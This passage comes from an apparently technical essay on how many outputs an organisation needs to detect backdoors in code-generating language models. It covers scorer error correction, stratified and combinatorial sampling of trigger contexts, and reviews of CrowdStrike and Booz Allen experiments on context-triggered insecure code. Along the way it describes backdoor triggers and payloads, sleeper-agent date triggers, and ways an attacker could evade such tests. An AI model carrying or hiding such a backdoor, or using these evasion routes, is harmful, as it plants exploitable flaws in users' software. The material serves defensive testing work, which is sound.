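flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

At a true rate of 20%, Semgrep would flag 36% of outputs and CodeQL 15%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, solves the equation for the true rate:

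true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples. Their confidence interval also accounts for the errors in those two estimates, which can be large. Suppose an organisation estimated Semgrep's error rates from 1,080 labelled programs, with the same split of flawed and secure code as Firouzi and Ghafari's data. At a true rate of 20%, the 95% interval would extend about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, however many outputs the model under test produced, while the backdoor at 0.13% prevalence raises the rate by only a tenth of a point.

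More labels would narrow the interval. Labelling additional secure programs would help most in this example, because uncertainty about specificity contributes about nine times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between secure and insecure programs.

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. In this example, J is only about 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.23 for CodeQL. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², so a small J makes the result unstable.

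The correction sometimes fails altogether, as it does for the BaxBench programs in the table. Sensitivity there is about 0.32 and specificity about 0.64. They add up to slightly less than 1, so J is negative and more flags would lower the estimated number of flaws. One cause is that the tasks require the server to accept connections from any address, which Semgrep reports as a mistake in its most frequent alert on this benchmark.

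The correction removes bias from an estimate of b but does not make a small rise easier to detect. If the scorers detected the payload as often as they detect other flaws, the counting test would need about 38 million outputs per model with CodeQL and 75 million with Semgrep, instead of 2.54 million.

Comparing two models adds another risk, because a scorer may judge one model's output more accurately than the other's. Fiedler found this with judges grading answers to biology exam questions, where one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In that subject, using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Comparing corrected rates therefore requires labelled examples from each model.

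### The work of checking flags by hand

If 20% of the 2,303 outputs had ordinary flaws, Semgrep would flag about 836 outputs, 249 with ordinary flaws and 587 as false alarms. CodeQL would flag about 354, including 197 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, checking them would take about 139 hours for Semgrep and 59 for CodeQL.

Because both tools miss some payloads, a 95% chance of flagging at least one takes 4,266 outputs with Semgrep and 6,777 with CodeQL, if each tool catches the payload at its average rate. Reviewers would then have to read about 1,550 flags from Semgrep or 1,040 from CodeQL. CodeQL misses more payloads but would still be cheaper if reading a flag costs much more than generating an output.

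The security company Theori scanned 28 applications that coding agents had built and got 8,827 detections, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. After Theori merged duplicates and built working attacks to confirm the rest, 434 remained.

Hand-checking removes false alarms but leaves ordinary flaws. A reviewer with 250 genuine vulnerabilities, two or three of them planted, still needs a way to tell which are unusual.

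### Searching for a repeated unusual flaw

In the sample-size formula, b is the rate of whatever the tester counts. It might be 20% for all vulnerabilities, 5% for path traversal, and one in 100,000 for one exact form, such as a call to a particular function with an odd combination of settings. If a clean model writes that form much less often than the trigger occurs, finding it a few times is strong evidence of a backdoor.

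Suppose the tester sorts flagged outputs into 1,000 rare forms, each of which a clean model writes once in 100,000 outputs. Suppose also that a backdoor with 0.13% prevalence always writes the same one of these forms when triggered, and that the scorer recognises it. In 4,094 outputs, that form has a 90% chance of appearing at least three times. A clean model has about a 1% chance of writing any of the 1,000 forms three times, so the tester can reject a model when any form appears a third time. This takes a little over twice as many outputs as the test for an unmistakable payload, while the plain count takes 2.54 million per model.

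Rejecting a model at the second repetition would wrongly reject more than half of clean models, because they would repeat at least one form by chance. The threshold must rise as the trigger becomes rarer and the sample grows. At 0.01% prevalence, the tester would need eight repetitions and about 118,000 outputs. That is still far below 428 million, but the advantage shrinks as the trigger's prevalence approaches the rate at which clean models produce the form.

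Finding out which forms are rare takes the most work. Showing with 95% confidence that a clean model writes a particular form no more than once in 100,000 outputs takes about 300,000 clean outputs by the rule of three. The tester also needs software that recognises the same flaw when variable names and layout differ. A method that takes less work uses the first sample only to pick out a few suspicious forms, then looks for them in a fresh sample. The threshold can be lower because there are so few forms to test. An LLM judge is also more useful in this second step, since it only has to match code against a known flaw.

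Repetition alone is weak evidence of a planted flaw, because clean models also repeat flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all of their 32 models wrote code open to log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The Python samples they inspected had the same construction across model families. The search should therefore look for forms that are common in the model under test and rare elsewhere. An attacker can defeat it by using a common flaw as the payload or by training the model to vary the form. Rubel and colleagues mostly tested familiar mistakes as payloads, and for these the search might reduce b only to a few percent.

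### Searching for a flaw concentrated in one group

A common payload can still stand out if its trigger is concentrated in one part of the test pool. Suppose an organisation has 770 projects of equal size, and the trigger appears in every file of one project, Heron, and nowhere else. Only 0.13% of the whole pool then contains the trigger. If the backdoor always activates and b is 20%, the insecure rate in Heron rises from 20% to 100%.

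Six outputs from each of the 770 projects are then enough, or 4,620 in all. All six from Heron would be vulnerable. A clean project with a 20% baseline would produce six vulnerable outputs out of six 0.0064% of the time, so the chance that any of the 770 would do so is just under 5%.

A less reliable backdoor takes more outputs to detect. At an activation rate of 50%, the tester needs 36 outputs from each project and a threshold of 18 vulnerable ones, for a total of 27,720 outputs. Counting flaws over the whole pool would take about 10 million outputs per model. A poor scorer raises the number of outputs needed more than an unreliable backdoor does. With Semgrep's average error rates, detecting even a backdoor that always activates would take around 200 outputs per project, or 150,000 in all.

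This search works only if the tester's groups match the trigger. Grouping files by project would reveal a trigger specific to Heron, but not one that depends on a licence notice scattered across hundreds of projects. The tester can regroup the same outputs by library, file header or programming language. Each new grouping creates more chances of a false alarm, but allowing for them takes only slightly more outputs. With five groupings of 770 groups each, the example above needs seven outputs per group instead of six.

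A backdoor is much harder to detect when only some of a project's files contain the trigger. If one Heron file in 20 contained it, Heron's insecure rate would rise only from 20% to 24%, and the tester would need about 2,700 outputs from every project to detect the increase.

The other difficulty is that clean groups differ in their ordinary flaws. In Theori's applications, access-control flaws made up 11% of the findings in small builds and 28% in a large content-management system. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured a 73% baseline for Go programs that verify signatures. At that rate, a clean group would produce six vulnerable outputs in a row about 15% of the time. The tester therefore has to use a separate baseline for each kind of group, or treat a high rate as a reason to investigate the group further rather than reject the model.

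## Which contexts the test covers

Every sample size so far depends on ρ, the share of contexts in the test pool that contain the trigger. If none do, ρ is zero. The probability of detection is then also zero unless the backdoor leaks, however many contexts the organisation draws.

### A trigger the pool does not contain

The Linux kernel experiment that Mada describes shows how much the choice of pool matters. It covered five openly available models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, all with the same backdoor. When a model had to fix a security flaw in a kernel file, it did so correctly but also added a harmless line that writes "Hacked" to the system log.

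Mada gave each model 941 prompts, 613 about Linux kernel files and 328 about other C projects, other operating systems such as FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and code in Python, JavaScript and Go. All five models added the line in every kernel fix and in none of the others.

A tester who drew three prompts at random from all 941 would have had about a 96% chance of seeing the payload. But 328 of those prompts don't trigger it, so a tester who used only those would have missed it even after running them all. HumanEval would also have missed it, since its problems are all short Python functions.

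Most of the experiment's kernel prompts (463) concerned files that the models had not seen in training, but there were only four such files. By the rule of three, a clean run of 328 prompts is also compatible with a leakage rate of up to 0.9%. Mada works for the security company AISLE, and the article promotes AISLE's commercial code-analysis platform, which can run on downloaded models.

### Random and stratified samples

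A simple random sample gives every context in the pool the same chance of selection. A stratified sample first divides the pool into groups, such as projects or programming languages, and then draws at random within each group. Software engineers use a similar approach called partition testing, in which they try to form groups whose members behave alike so that one or two tests can represent the whole group.

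Partition testing guarantees that the test reaches every group, but Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, found it only slightly better than random testing for the same number of tests. According to Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, many people found this surprising, and later simulations gave similar results. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found in a mathematical analysis that partition testing does well when at least one group has a high concentration of failures. It can do much worse than random testing when failures are spread thinly across groups that the tester samples too little.

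Both cases can arise with backdoors. In the company with 770 projects of equal size, the trigger might appear in every file in Heron and in no other file. If the backdoor always activates and the scorer recognises the payload, sampling one context from each project is certain to expose it, while a random sample of 770 contexts has a 63% chance. If the trigger is instead a licence notice in 0.13% of the files in every project, both samples have a 63% chance of exposing it.

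The advantage also shrinks when the backdoor or the scorer is unreliable. If a completion in Heron yields a flagged payload 40% of the time, sampling three contexts from each project gives a 78% chance of detection, compared with 70% for a random sample of the same size. If the rate is 1.4%, both designs have about a 4% chance.

The detection probability also depends on how the tester divides the sample between groups. If each group's share of the sample matches its share of the pool, the detection probability is at least as high as with random sampling, wherever the trigger is. Chen and Yu proved that no other division guarantees this. Suppose web code makes up 90% of a pool, 0.13% of all contexts contain the trigger, and the test uses 2,300 contexts. The table shows the detection probability if the backdoor always activates and the scorer is perfect.

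| Where the trigger occurs | Random sample | 90% web code, 10% other | Half web code, half other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in web code | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Only in other code | 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

An even split is a bet that the attacker has targeted the smaller group. It needs a justification, which may be that the smaller group handles payments or passwords. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argue that partition testing is only as good as the information used to form the groups. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) is more favourable to the method and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect.

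A tester with no such information can still improve a little on random sampling. Chen and colleagues describe dividing the inputs into as many equal groups as there are tests and drawing one input from each. In trials on published programs with planted errors, this improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, and by 27% at best. When the groups are unequal and the tests can't be divided in exact proportion to group size, they suggest taking one test from every group and then repeatedly adding a test to whichever group has the lowest sampling rate.

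How the sample is chosen also limits what a clean result can support. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests that look for failures from tests that build confidence in everyday use. The first kind calls for unusual inputs, and the second for inputs that resemble normal work. A clean random or proportional sample supports the 3/n bound for the whole pool, but a sample weighted towards payment code does so only if the tester corrects for the weighting. An organisation that wants both kinds of test can fix the size of a random sample first, then add a targeted sample and report the two results separately.

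### Triggers that combine several conditions

A trigger may require several conditions at once, such as a particular library, a particular directory and a particular comment. Each may be common while the combination is rare. Combinatorial testing addresses this with a small set of tests that together include every combination of a given number of conditions.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of software that has to run on 72 platforms, each a mix of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests are enough to include every pair of components. Such a set of tests is called a covering array. Its strength, t, is the size of the combinations it covers, so an array that covers all pairs has strength 2.

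For a code model, the tester might vary four features of the context, with three options each. That gives 81 possible contexts, but a well-chosen set of nine includes every pair of options from any two features.

| Context | Library | Directory | Opening comment | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flask | billing | GNU licence | Complete a function |
| 2 | Flask | web | MIT licence | Fix a bug |
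| 3 | Flask | tools | None | Write a test |
| 4 | Requests | billing | MIT licence | Write a test |
| 5 | Requests | web | None | Complete a function |
| 6 | Requests | tools | GNU licence | Fix a bug |
| 7 | SQLAlchemy | billing | None | Fix a bug |
| 8 | SQLAlchemy | web | GNU licence | Write a test |
| 9 | SQLAlchemy | tools | MIT licence | Complete a function |

Context 1 contains the trigger if it is Flask together with the GNU licence. If the trigger is Flask, the web directory and the GNU licence together, none of the nine contexts contains it. These contexts include only nine of the 27 combinations of library, directory and comment. Covering every combination of three settings takes an array of strength 3, which needs 27 contexts here. If 27 contexts were instead drawn at random from the 81, with repeats allowed, they would have a 64% chance of including the three-part trigger. Reaching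 95% would take 80 draws.

A single completion with the trigger present can miss an unreliable backdoor. If a triggered completion contains a flagged payload half the time, the tester needs five completions of each context for a 97% chance of detection, or 135 completions in all.

Kuhn and colleagues give the size of an array of strength t as roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, for n features with v options each, so adding options enlarges the array much more than adding features does. An array of strength 3 also needs at least as many contexts as the product of its three largest option counts, which is 24,000 for 40 libraries, 30 directories and 20 comments.

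Kuhn and colleagues justify small values of t with data on ordinary software failures. In a NASA database system, a single condition caused 67% of failures, and combinations of up to three caused 98%. In all the systems they studied, no failure needed more than six conditions. But these failures were accidental, and an attacker who knows that testers stop at three conditions can use four, provided the model can learn the combination.

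Research on hardware offers evidence about deliberate triggers. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos simulated an encryption circuit with hidden logic that activated when up to eight chosen input bits had particular values. An array of 17,544 inputs covered every pattern of values for any eight of 128 bits. An array activated the hidden logic whenever it covered every pattern for at least as many bits as the trigger used. In *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits*, Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022) presented a method that also identifies the trigger and, under specific assumptions, is guaranteed to succeed for every pattern up to a chosen length.

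Random inputs did about as well as the arrays in experiments by Voyiatzis and colleagues. Four eight-bit triggers activated between 43 and 142 times with the arrays, and between 62 and 82 times with the same number of random inputs. The detection formula explains this result, since a random input matches a given eight-bit pattern one time in 256, and 17,544 inputs should therefore match it about 69 times. The arrays' advantage was that they were guaranteed to include every pattern they were built to cover, while the random sets the researchers examined always missed some.

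Such guarantees are harder to get for a code model. The circuit had a fixed list of inputs with two values each, and the researchers could compare every output with a trusted version. A code model's context has no fixed list of features, so the array covers only the features and options that the tester thought to include. If the trigger depends on an author's name and the array doesn't vary names, increasing the array's strength won't help find it.

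A covering array may also contain combinations that never occur in real files, such as a payment library in a directory of graphics tools, and building realistic contexts for them takes work. Checking how many combinations an existing random sample includes takes less. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe measures that do this for any set of tests, so the tester can add contexts only where important combinations are missing.

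### Phrases too numerous to try

Trying every possible fixed phrase is practical only for very short ones. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token triggers, 2.5 billion two-token triggers and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token triggers. At a million completions a second, trying each three-token trigger once would take almost four years, and the GNU licence line is longer than three tokens.

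It helps a little that one context can contain many phrases, since a 2,000-token file has about 2,000 overlapping three-token sequences. But even if every context contained a different set, covering every possible three-token sequence would take more than 60 billion contexts.

The attacker doesn't have this problem, and neither does a tester who checks only phrases that already exist. If an organisation has 10,000 files of 2,000 tokens each, running the model on all of them exposes it to every three-token phrase they contain, at most 20 million. A tester who suspects opening comments can extract each distinct one and place it above a task that invites a security flaw. This takes at most 10,000 contexts, and a comment found in one file is tested as much as one found in thousands. Using the model itself to search for unknown triggers is a separate approach.

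### Estimating what the sample has missed

A tester can estimate how much of the pool a random sample has failed to reach. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It starts by sorting the sampled contexts into types, for example by opening comment. If n₁ types appear exactly once in a sample of n contexts, then:

estimated share of the pool belonging to unseen types = n₁ / n

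Types that appear only once in a sample suggest that the pool contains others the sample missed. Suppose 115 of 2,303 sampled contexts each have an opening comment that appears nowhere else in the sample. Then an estimated 115/2,303, or about 5%, of contexts in the pool have an opening comment that the sample doesn't include. If the trigger is one of those comments, it probably appears in no more than about 5% of contexts, and likely far fewer, because all the unseen comments together account for that 5%.

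The estimate depends on how the tester defines a type. If types are programming languages, the sample may contain every language many times, which makes the estimate zero. If types are exact file contents, nearly every context is unique, and the estimate is close to 100%. A low estimate is reassuring only for triggers that match the types the tester used. Even then, the test can miss backdoors in the types it reached, because a single completion has a 70% chance of missing a backdoor with a 30% activation rate.

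Good–Turing estimation predicts what further draws from the same pool would contain, so it can't reveal anything about a trigger that is absent from the pool. A tester who sampled heavily from a pool with no Linux kernel code could get an estimate of zero unseen types and still know nothing about how the model behaves on kernel files.

### Sampling the organisation's own code

The choice of pool matters because the organisation mainly needs to know whether the model is safe for its own use, not for every possible victim. A backdoor can harm the organisation through its own developers only if it activates in contexts that they produce. If the test draws from those contexts, the trigger should be more common in the pool than in a public set of tasks, even if the attacker chose it because it is rare in other people's code.

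Testing on files from the targeted project can greatly reduce the number of contexts needed to detect a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor responds to Heron, one of 770 projects, and a triggered completion yields a flagged payload 56% of the time. A 95% chance of detection takes 4,118 contexts if they are drawn at random from all 770 projects, but only four if they all come from Heron. Testing on public tasks would not be enough at any sample size. These figures assume that clean models never write the payload.

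Mada recommends testing a downloaded model in the contexts an attacker would most want to reach. For most companies, these probably include code that handles logins, payments, encryption keys and software updates. A company can sample these contexts heavily without knowing anything about the trigger.

The argument does not cover harm from code written outside the organisation. A company that runs Linux could be harmed by a backdoored model even if its own developers never edit the kernel, because someone else might use the model to edit it. Rejecting the model would not protect the company from this harm, so this is a gap in the company's defences more than a fault in the acceptance test.

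A more serious objection is that the attacker may need only one success. Even if the organisation tests with its own contexts, it still needs three tests for every later use to detect a backdoor that produces one payload on average, or about 300,000 contexts for 100,000 uses. An attacker this restrained risks failure, however, because developers discard many completions and reviewers catch some flaws. If only one payload in 20 reaches the finished product, the attacker needs about 20 activations in those 100,000 uses to expect one success. That is a rate of 0.02%, which a test of about 15,000 contexts would probably reveal.

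Code also changes after the test. Chen and colleagues raise this problem for any test based on expected use, because the pattern of use may be unknown for new software, may change over time, and may differ between users. A pool drawn in October contains nothing from a project that starts in December. The organisation can test again whenever a project begins. If every file in the new project contains the trigger and each completion has a 30% chance of containing a flagged payload, testing nine contexts gives a 96% chance of detection.

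Retesting does not help when an outsider can choose when to activate the backdoor. An attacker could train the model to respond to an unusual phrase, wait until the organisation has adopted the model, and then put the phrase into a bug report, a proposed code change or the documentation of a library that its developers use. Until then, the phrase appears nowhere in the organisation's files, so ρ is zero in every pool drawn from them. Voyiatzis and colleagues assume that hardware attackers want to control activation in this way, through an external input. With a code model, the attacker needs a way to get text into the victim's contexts. The case for testing on one's own code is therefore strong for triggers already in that code, but very weak for triggers that somebody can add later.

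### Conditions outside the code

Test contexts built from a pool of source files contain different code but may otherwise be the same. In Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Mada recounts, the model's behaviour depended on the year given in the prompt. If every context in a test gives the year as 2023, a backdoor triggered by the year 2024 will not activate, however varied the code is.

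To cover triggers that depend on the date, testers should vary the date along with the code. If the backdoor is reliable, a few dozen contexts with dates spread over ten years would be enough to find a trigger that covers a whole year. A trigger that works on only one day of the year would take about 1,100 contexts with random dates, or about 840,000 if it also requires a project that makes up 0.13% of the pool. A date can only activate the backdoor if it is in the model's context, so a tester should first check whether the organisation's coding tools put it there. The tester should also check this for the user's name, the operating system and the standing instructions that a coding agent receives.

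Later customisation of the model can also act as a condition, as *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated with image classifiers. The attack targets people who download a model and adapt it by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to add to every image. The trigger was a small white square in one corner.

The downloaded model assigned images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model with 1,000 classes. After the victim adapted the model to a new task, the rate was about 97% to 99%. A test of the downloaded model would therefore have missed the backdoor even if every test image contained the trigger.

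The attacker did not need to know exactly how the victim would adapt the model. In one test, Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with one collection of everyday images and the victim adapted the model with a different one, but the trigger still worked 97.64% of the time. When they prepared the attack with photographs of faces instead, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly, so a victim would have noticed.

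Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* notes that there is no record of this attack outside the laboratory, and that it depends on the victim using prompt learning. The experiments don't show how well such an attack would work on code models, but they are still a good reason to test a model in the form developers will use. If the organisation later fine-tunes the model on its own repositories, the earlier test result applies to a model it no longer uses.

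### Triggers that respond to near misses

So far, we have treated every context as either containing the trigger or not. Some backdoors also activate in contexts that only resemble the trigger.

A study posted as a preprint in July 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, tested whether backdoors in a small code model with 350 million parameters also respond to changes they were not trained on. Some versions of the model had a single structural trigger, such as a renamed variable or a line of dead code. The researchers tested each of these versions on four other structural changes. According to the abstract, the models wrote the payload in 42% to 55% of these cases. In the full results, the rates were 35% to 55% for four of the five triggers but no more than 7% for the fifth, a renamed function.

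Triggers made of exact comments were more precise than structural triggers. They worked about 91% of the time, while paraphrases of them worked 14.5% to 22% of the time. On code with no trigger, models with comment triggers wrote a payload 2% of the time, and models with all five structural triggers did so 17.5% of the time. The payloads were obvious, such as a command to open a connection to an outside server. At those rates, sampling 149 such contexts would have a 95% chance of revealing the comment backdoors, and sampling 16 would have the same chance of revealing the structural ones.

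Near misses add a second term to the detectable rate. If a share ρ′ of contexts resembles the trigger without containing it, and the model writes the payload in those contexts with probability a′, then:

detectable rate = (ρa + ρ′a′)s

If a trigger occurs in 0.01% of contexts and works 90% of the time, a 95% chance of detecting the backdoor requires about 33,000 contexts, even with a perfect scorer. If another 2% of contexts are similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor 20% of the time, 731 contexts are enough. Nearly all of the detection probability then comes from these similar contexts.

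A tester can't assume that a backdoor will be this imprecise. The preprint's results come from one small model, and an attacker has good reason to prefer a trigger that does nothing in other contexts. In Mada's experiment, none of the five models wrote the payload for the FreeBSD or OpenBSD kernels, which were about as close to Linux as a tester could get.

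## Changing the context and watching for a change in security

A tester can also give one model the same coding tasks twice, change a detail that should not affect the code, and compare how often the two sets of answers are insecure. The detail might be the customer's name, the customer's country or the comment at the top of the file. Because this within-model comparison uses the same tasks, a gap between the two sets can't come from a difference in difficulty. The tester also puts the detail into every context of one set, so its prevalence there is 100%, however rare it is in real files.

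Three companies published experiments of this kind on Chinese models in 2025 and 2026. They were looking mainly for political bias, but the same method would expose a backdoor that responds to a customer's name.

### CrowdStrike's experiment

The most detailed account is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company, which sells security software, tested DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model with 671 billion parameters. It ran the model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

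The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. They gave each model a standing instruction that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They had 24 descriptions of the customer and eight geopolitical phrases, and could leave out either part or both. They tested 121 of the 225 possible combinations. With five repeats of each task, every model in the study received 30,250 prompts.

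An LLM judge rated each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, one person rated 85 of the responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. The company also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it does not publish the statistical test behind this claim.

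### What 250 responses can show

Each configuration (one combination of phrases) produced 250 responses, five for each of the 50 tasks. A rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable responses, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline, so the Tibet result depends on a difference of about 20 responses.

The usual test computes z, the gap divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. If we treat all the responses as independent, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points and z is about 2.2. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time if the phrase had no effect. That would pass the common 5% threshold for a single comparison chosen in advance.

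But the experiment allowed 120 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowers it to 0.042%, which requires a z of about 3.5. With 250 responses, a phrase would have to raise the observed rate from 19% to about 33% to pass.

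An effect the size of the Tibet result would pass the corrected threshold only about 9% of the time. The table shows how many responses per configuration are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a 19% baseline, again assuming responses are independent. The bottom row's figures are rough because the formula is less accurate for small samples.

| Insecure rate with the added phrase | One comparison | Eight comparisons | 120 comparisons |
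|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2,840 | 4,630 | 6,910 |
| 27.2% | 411 | 670 | 1,000 |
| 35% | 117 | 191 | 285 |
| 50% | 33 | 54 | 81 |
| 75% | 9 | 14 | 21 |

At 1,000 responses per configuration, the whole experiment would take 121,000 responses per model, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected. Other ways of improving the experiment require fewer responses.

One option is to group the configurations by geopolitical phrase. If the 121 configurations divide evenly among the eight phrases and the option of no phrase, each group has about 3,360 responses. Comparing each phrase with no phrase takes only eight comparisons, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to about 22.5%. CrowdStrike's general statement about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet may come from a grouped comparison like this. If so, it's much better supported than the single example of the control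 system.

The tester can also collect more baseline responses, since every comparison uses them. Collecting eleven times as many would make the experiment only 8% larger but raise the chance of detecting the Tibet effect from 9% to about 24%.

The tester can detect more by adding a second round. They rank all 120 phrases by their insecure rate in the first round, keep the worst five, and collect 750 new responses for each of them and for the baseline. The correction for multiple comparisons then covers only five comparisons. If just one phrase has a real effect, of the size reported for Tibet, the tester has about an 80% chance of detecting it with fewer than 35,000 responses in total. The second round must use new data because some of the five phrases will have ranked among the worst by chance.

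The same selection affects how large the published effect looks. CrowdStrike gave the control system in Tibet as one example from a long list. If the company chose it because the gap was striking, repeating the experiment would probably produce a smaller gap.

### Five repeats are not five tasks

The calculations so far treat 250 responses as 250 separate pieces of evidence. They came from only 50 tasks, however, and a task that invites a flaw once is likely to invite it again. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. For m repeats of each task:

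effective sample size = number of responses / [1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation]

If the correlation is 0.5, the 250 responses carry as much information about the model's average insecure rate as 83 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, so that all responses to a given task have the same result, they carry only as much as 50.

Using the same tasks in both configurations recovers some of this loss. The tester calculates each task's insecure rate with and without the phrase, subtracts one from the other, and analyses the 50 differences. A task that is hard to get right in both configurations has a higher insecure rate in both, so the subtraction removes much of the variation between tasks. How much it removes depends on whether the phrase has a similar effect on every task.

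The table applies this to the Tibet result, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.5. CrowdStrike doesn't publish results by task, so the real value is unknown.

| Analysis of 250 responses per configuration | Standard error (percentage points) | z |
|---|---|---|
| All responses independent | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Different tasks in each configuration | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Same tasks, rates correlated at 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
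| Same tasks, rates perfectly correlated | 2.7 | 3.1 |

With five repeats, pairing exactly offsets the clustering when the correlation between a task's two rates is 0.8. If the phrase affects all tasks alike, the paired test is more sensitive than a test on 250 independent responses. The correlation falls and the paired test becomes less sensitive if the phrase affects only some tasks, such as those involving databases.

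Because of clustering, a tester enlarging the experiment will generally learn more from adding tasks than from adding repeats. Suppose the budget is 1,000 responses per configuration, the correlation between a task's two rates is 0.8, and the test corrects for 120 comparisons. Five repeats of 200 tasks would detect the Tibet effect 80% of the time, while 20 repeats of the original 50 tasks would detect it 22% of the time. The extra repeats measure those 50 tasks more precisely but give little information about other tasks, so they are more useful to an organisation that cares only about those 50.

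### Scorers and refusals that depend on the context

The within-model comparison removes differences in the tasks, but the scoring can still create a difference in measured security. A judge told that the code is for a control system in Tibet may rate a flaw as more serious than the same flaw in a hobby project. CrowdStrike does not say whether it showed its judge the added phrases.

The judge probably made eight errors on the 85 labelled responses, based on the published accuracy figures. If half of them were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about 8% of secure programs as insecure. A rise in that rate to 18% for the Tibet prompts would produce the whole gap without any change in the code. Eighty-five labels are too few to rule this out. A tester can reduce the risk by hiding the standing instruction from the judge and removing the customer's name from the code before scoring.

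If the judge's error rates are the same in both configurations, its errors instead make a real gap look smaller. With the error rates above, an observed gap of 8.2 points would correspond to a true gap of about 10.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the task in detail in its reasoning. At that rate, only about 138 of the 250 responses in a configuration could be scored, and they might not be representative.

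Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model's code is insecure 10% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on hard ones. The average is 20%. If the model then refuses 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, the average over the remaining responses rises to 26%, even though its code for each kind of task is no less secure than before. Comparing rates task by task avoids this error, provided each task still has some responses.

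### Booz Allen's experiment

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes a broader experiment with less data for each comparison. In May 2026, the consulting firm tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The main report gives a total of more than 2,800 trials, while the technical appendix gives 3,389. Because of refusals, the firm could score only 1,016 of the 3,389 for vulnerabilities.

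The experiment had eight coding tasks, 27 trigger conditions, five user personas and up to 15 repeats. It used English and Mandarin prompts, but the published findings cover only the English ones. The firm asked for an internal administration console, either for an unspecified user or for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the console was for the agency. The scores of two of the other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

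These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of responses behind each one, which Booz Allen doesn't publish. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 conditions, each combination would have seven or eight. The firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times. With 15 responses in each of two conditions, the insecure rate would have to rise from 20% to about 65% for even a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A score that measures the number or severity of flaws may be more sensitive than a count of insecure programs, depending on how much the score varies between runs.

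The 130% increase is large enough to justify repeating the test with more data. The 5% increase could easily be chance. Some of the report's wording also goes beyond its data. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese vendor's model refused the China-related version of the test prompts "in all cases", but the average refusal rates it reports for such tasks range from 8% to 80%.

Parts of Booz Allen's design are worth copying. It included phrases that should make no difference, such as "for a local football fanclub website" and "for a personal blog". The spread of results among these phrases shows how far the rate moves when nothing important has changed. Booz Allen also paired China-related requests with similar ones about Russia, to check whether a model was refusing to help US agencies in general.

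The personas show how easily a test can change too much at once. The neutral persona was a senior software engineer with no other background. The American persona worked for a defence contractor, had to meet named security standards and took pride in writing hardened code. A difference in the security of their code could come from nationality, the type of employer or the instruction to write secure code. Booz Allen gave the Chinese persona similar security language, which makes the American and Chinese personas easier to compare. It also added a short prompt about a US federal agency to separate the customer's effect from that of the security instructions.

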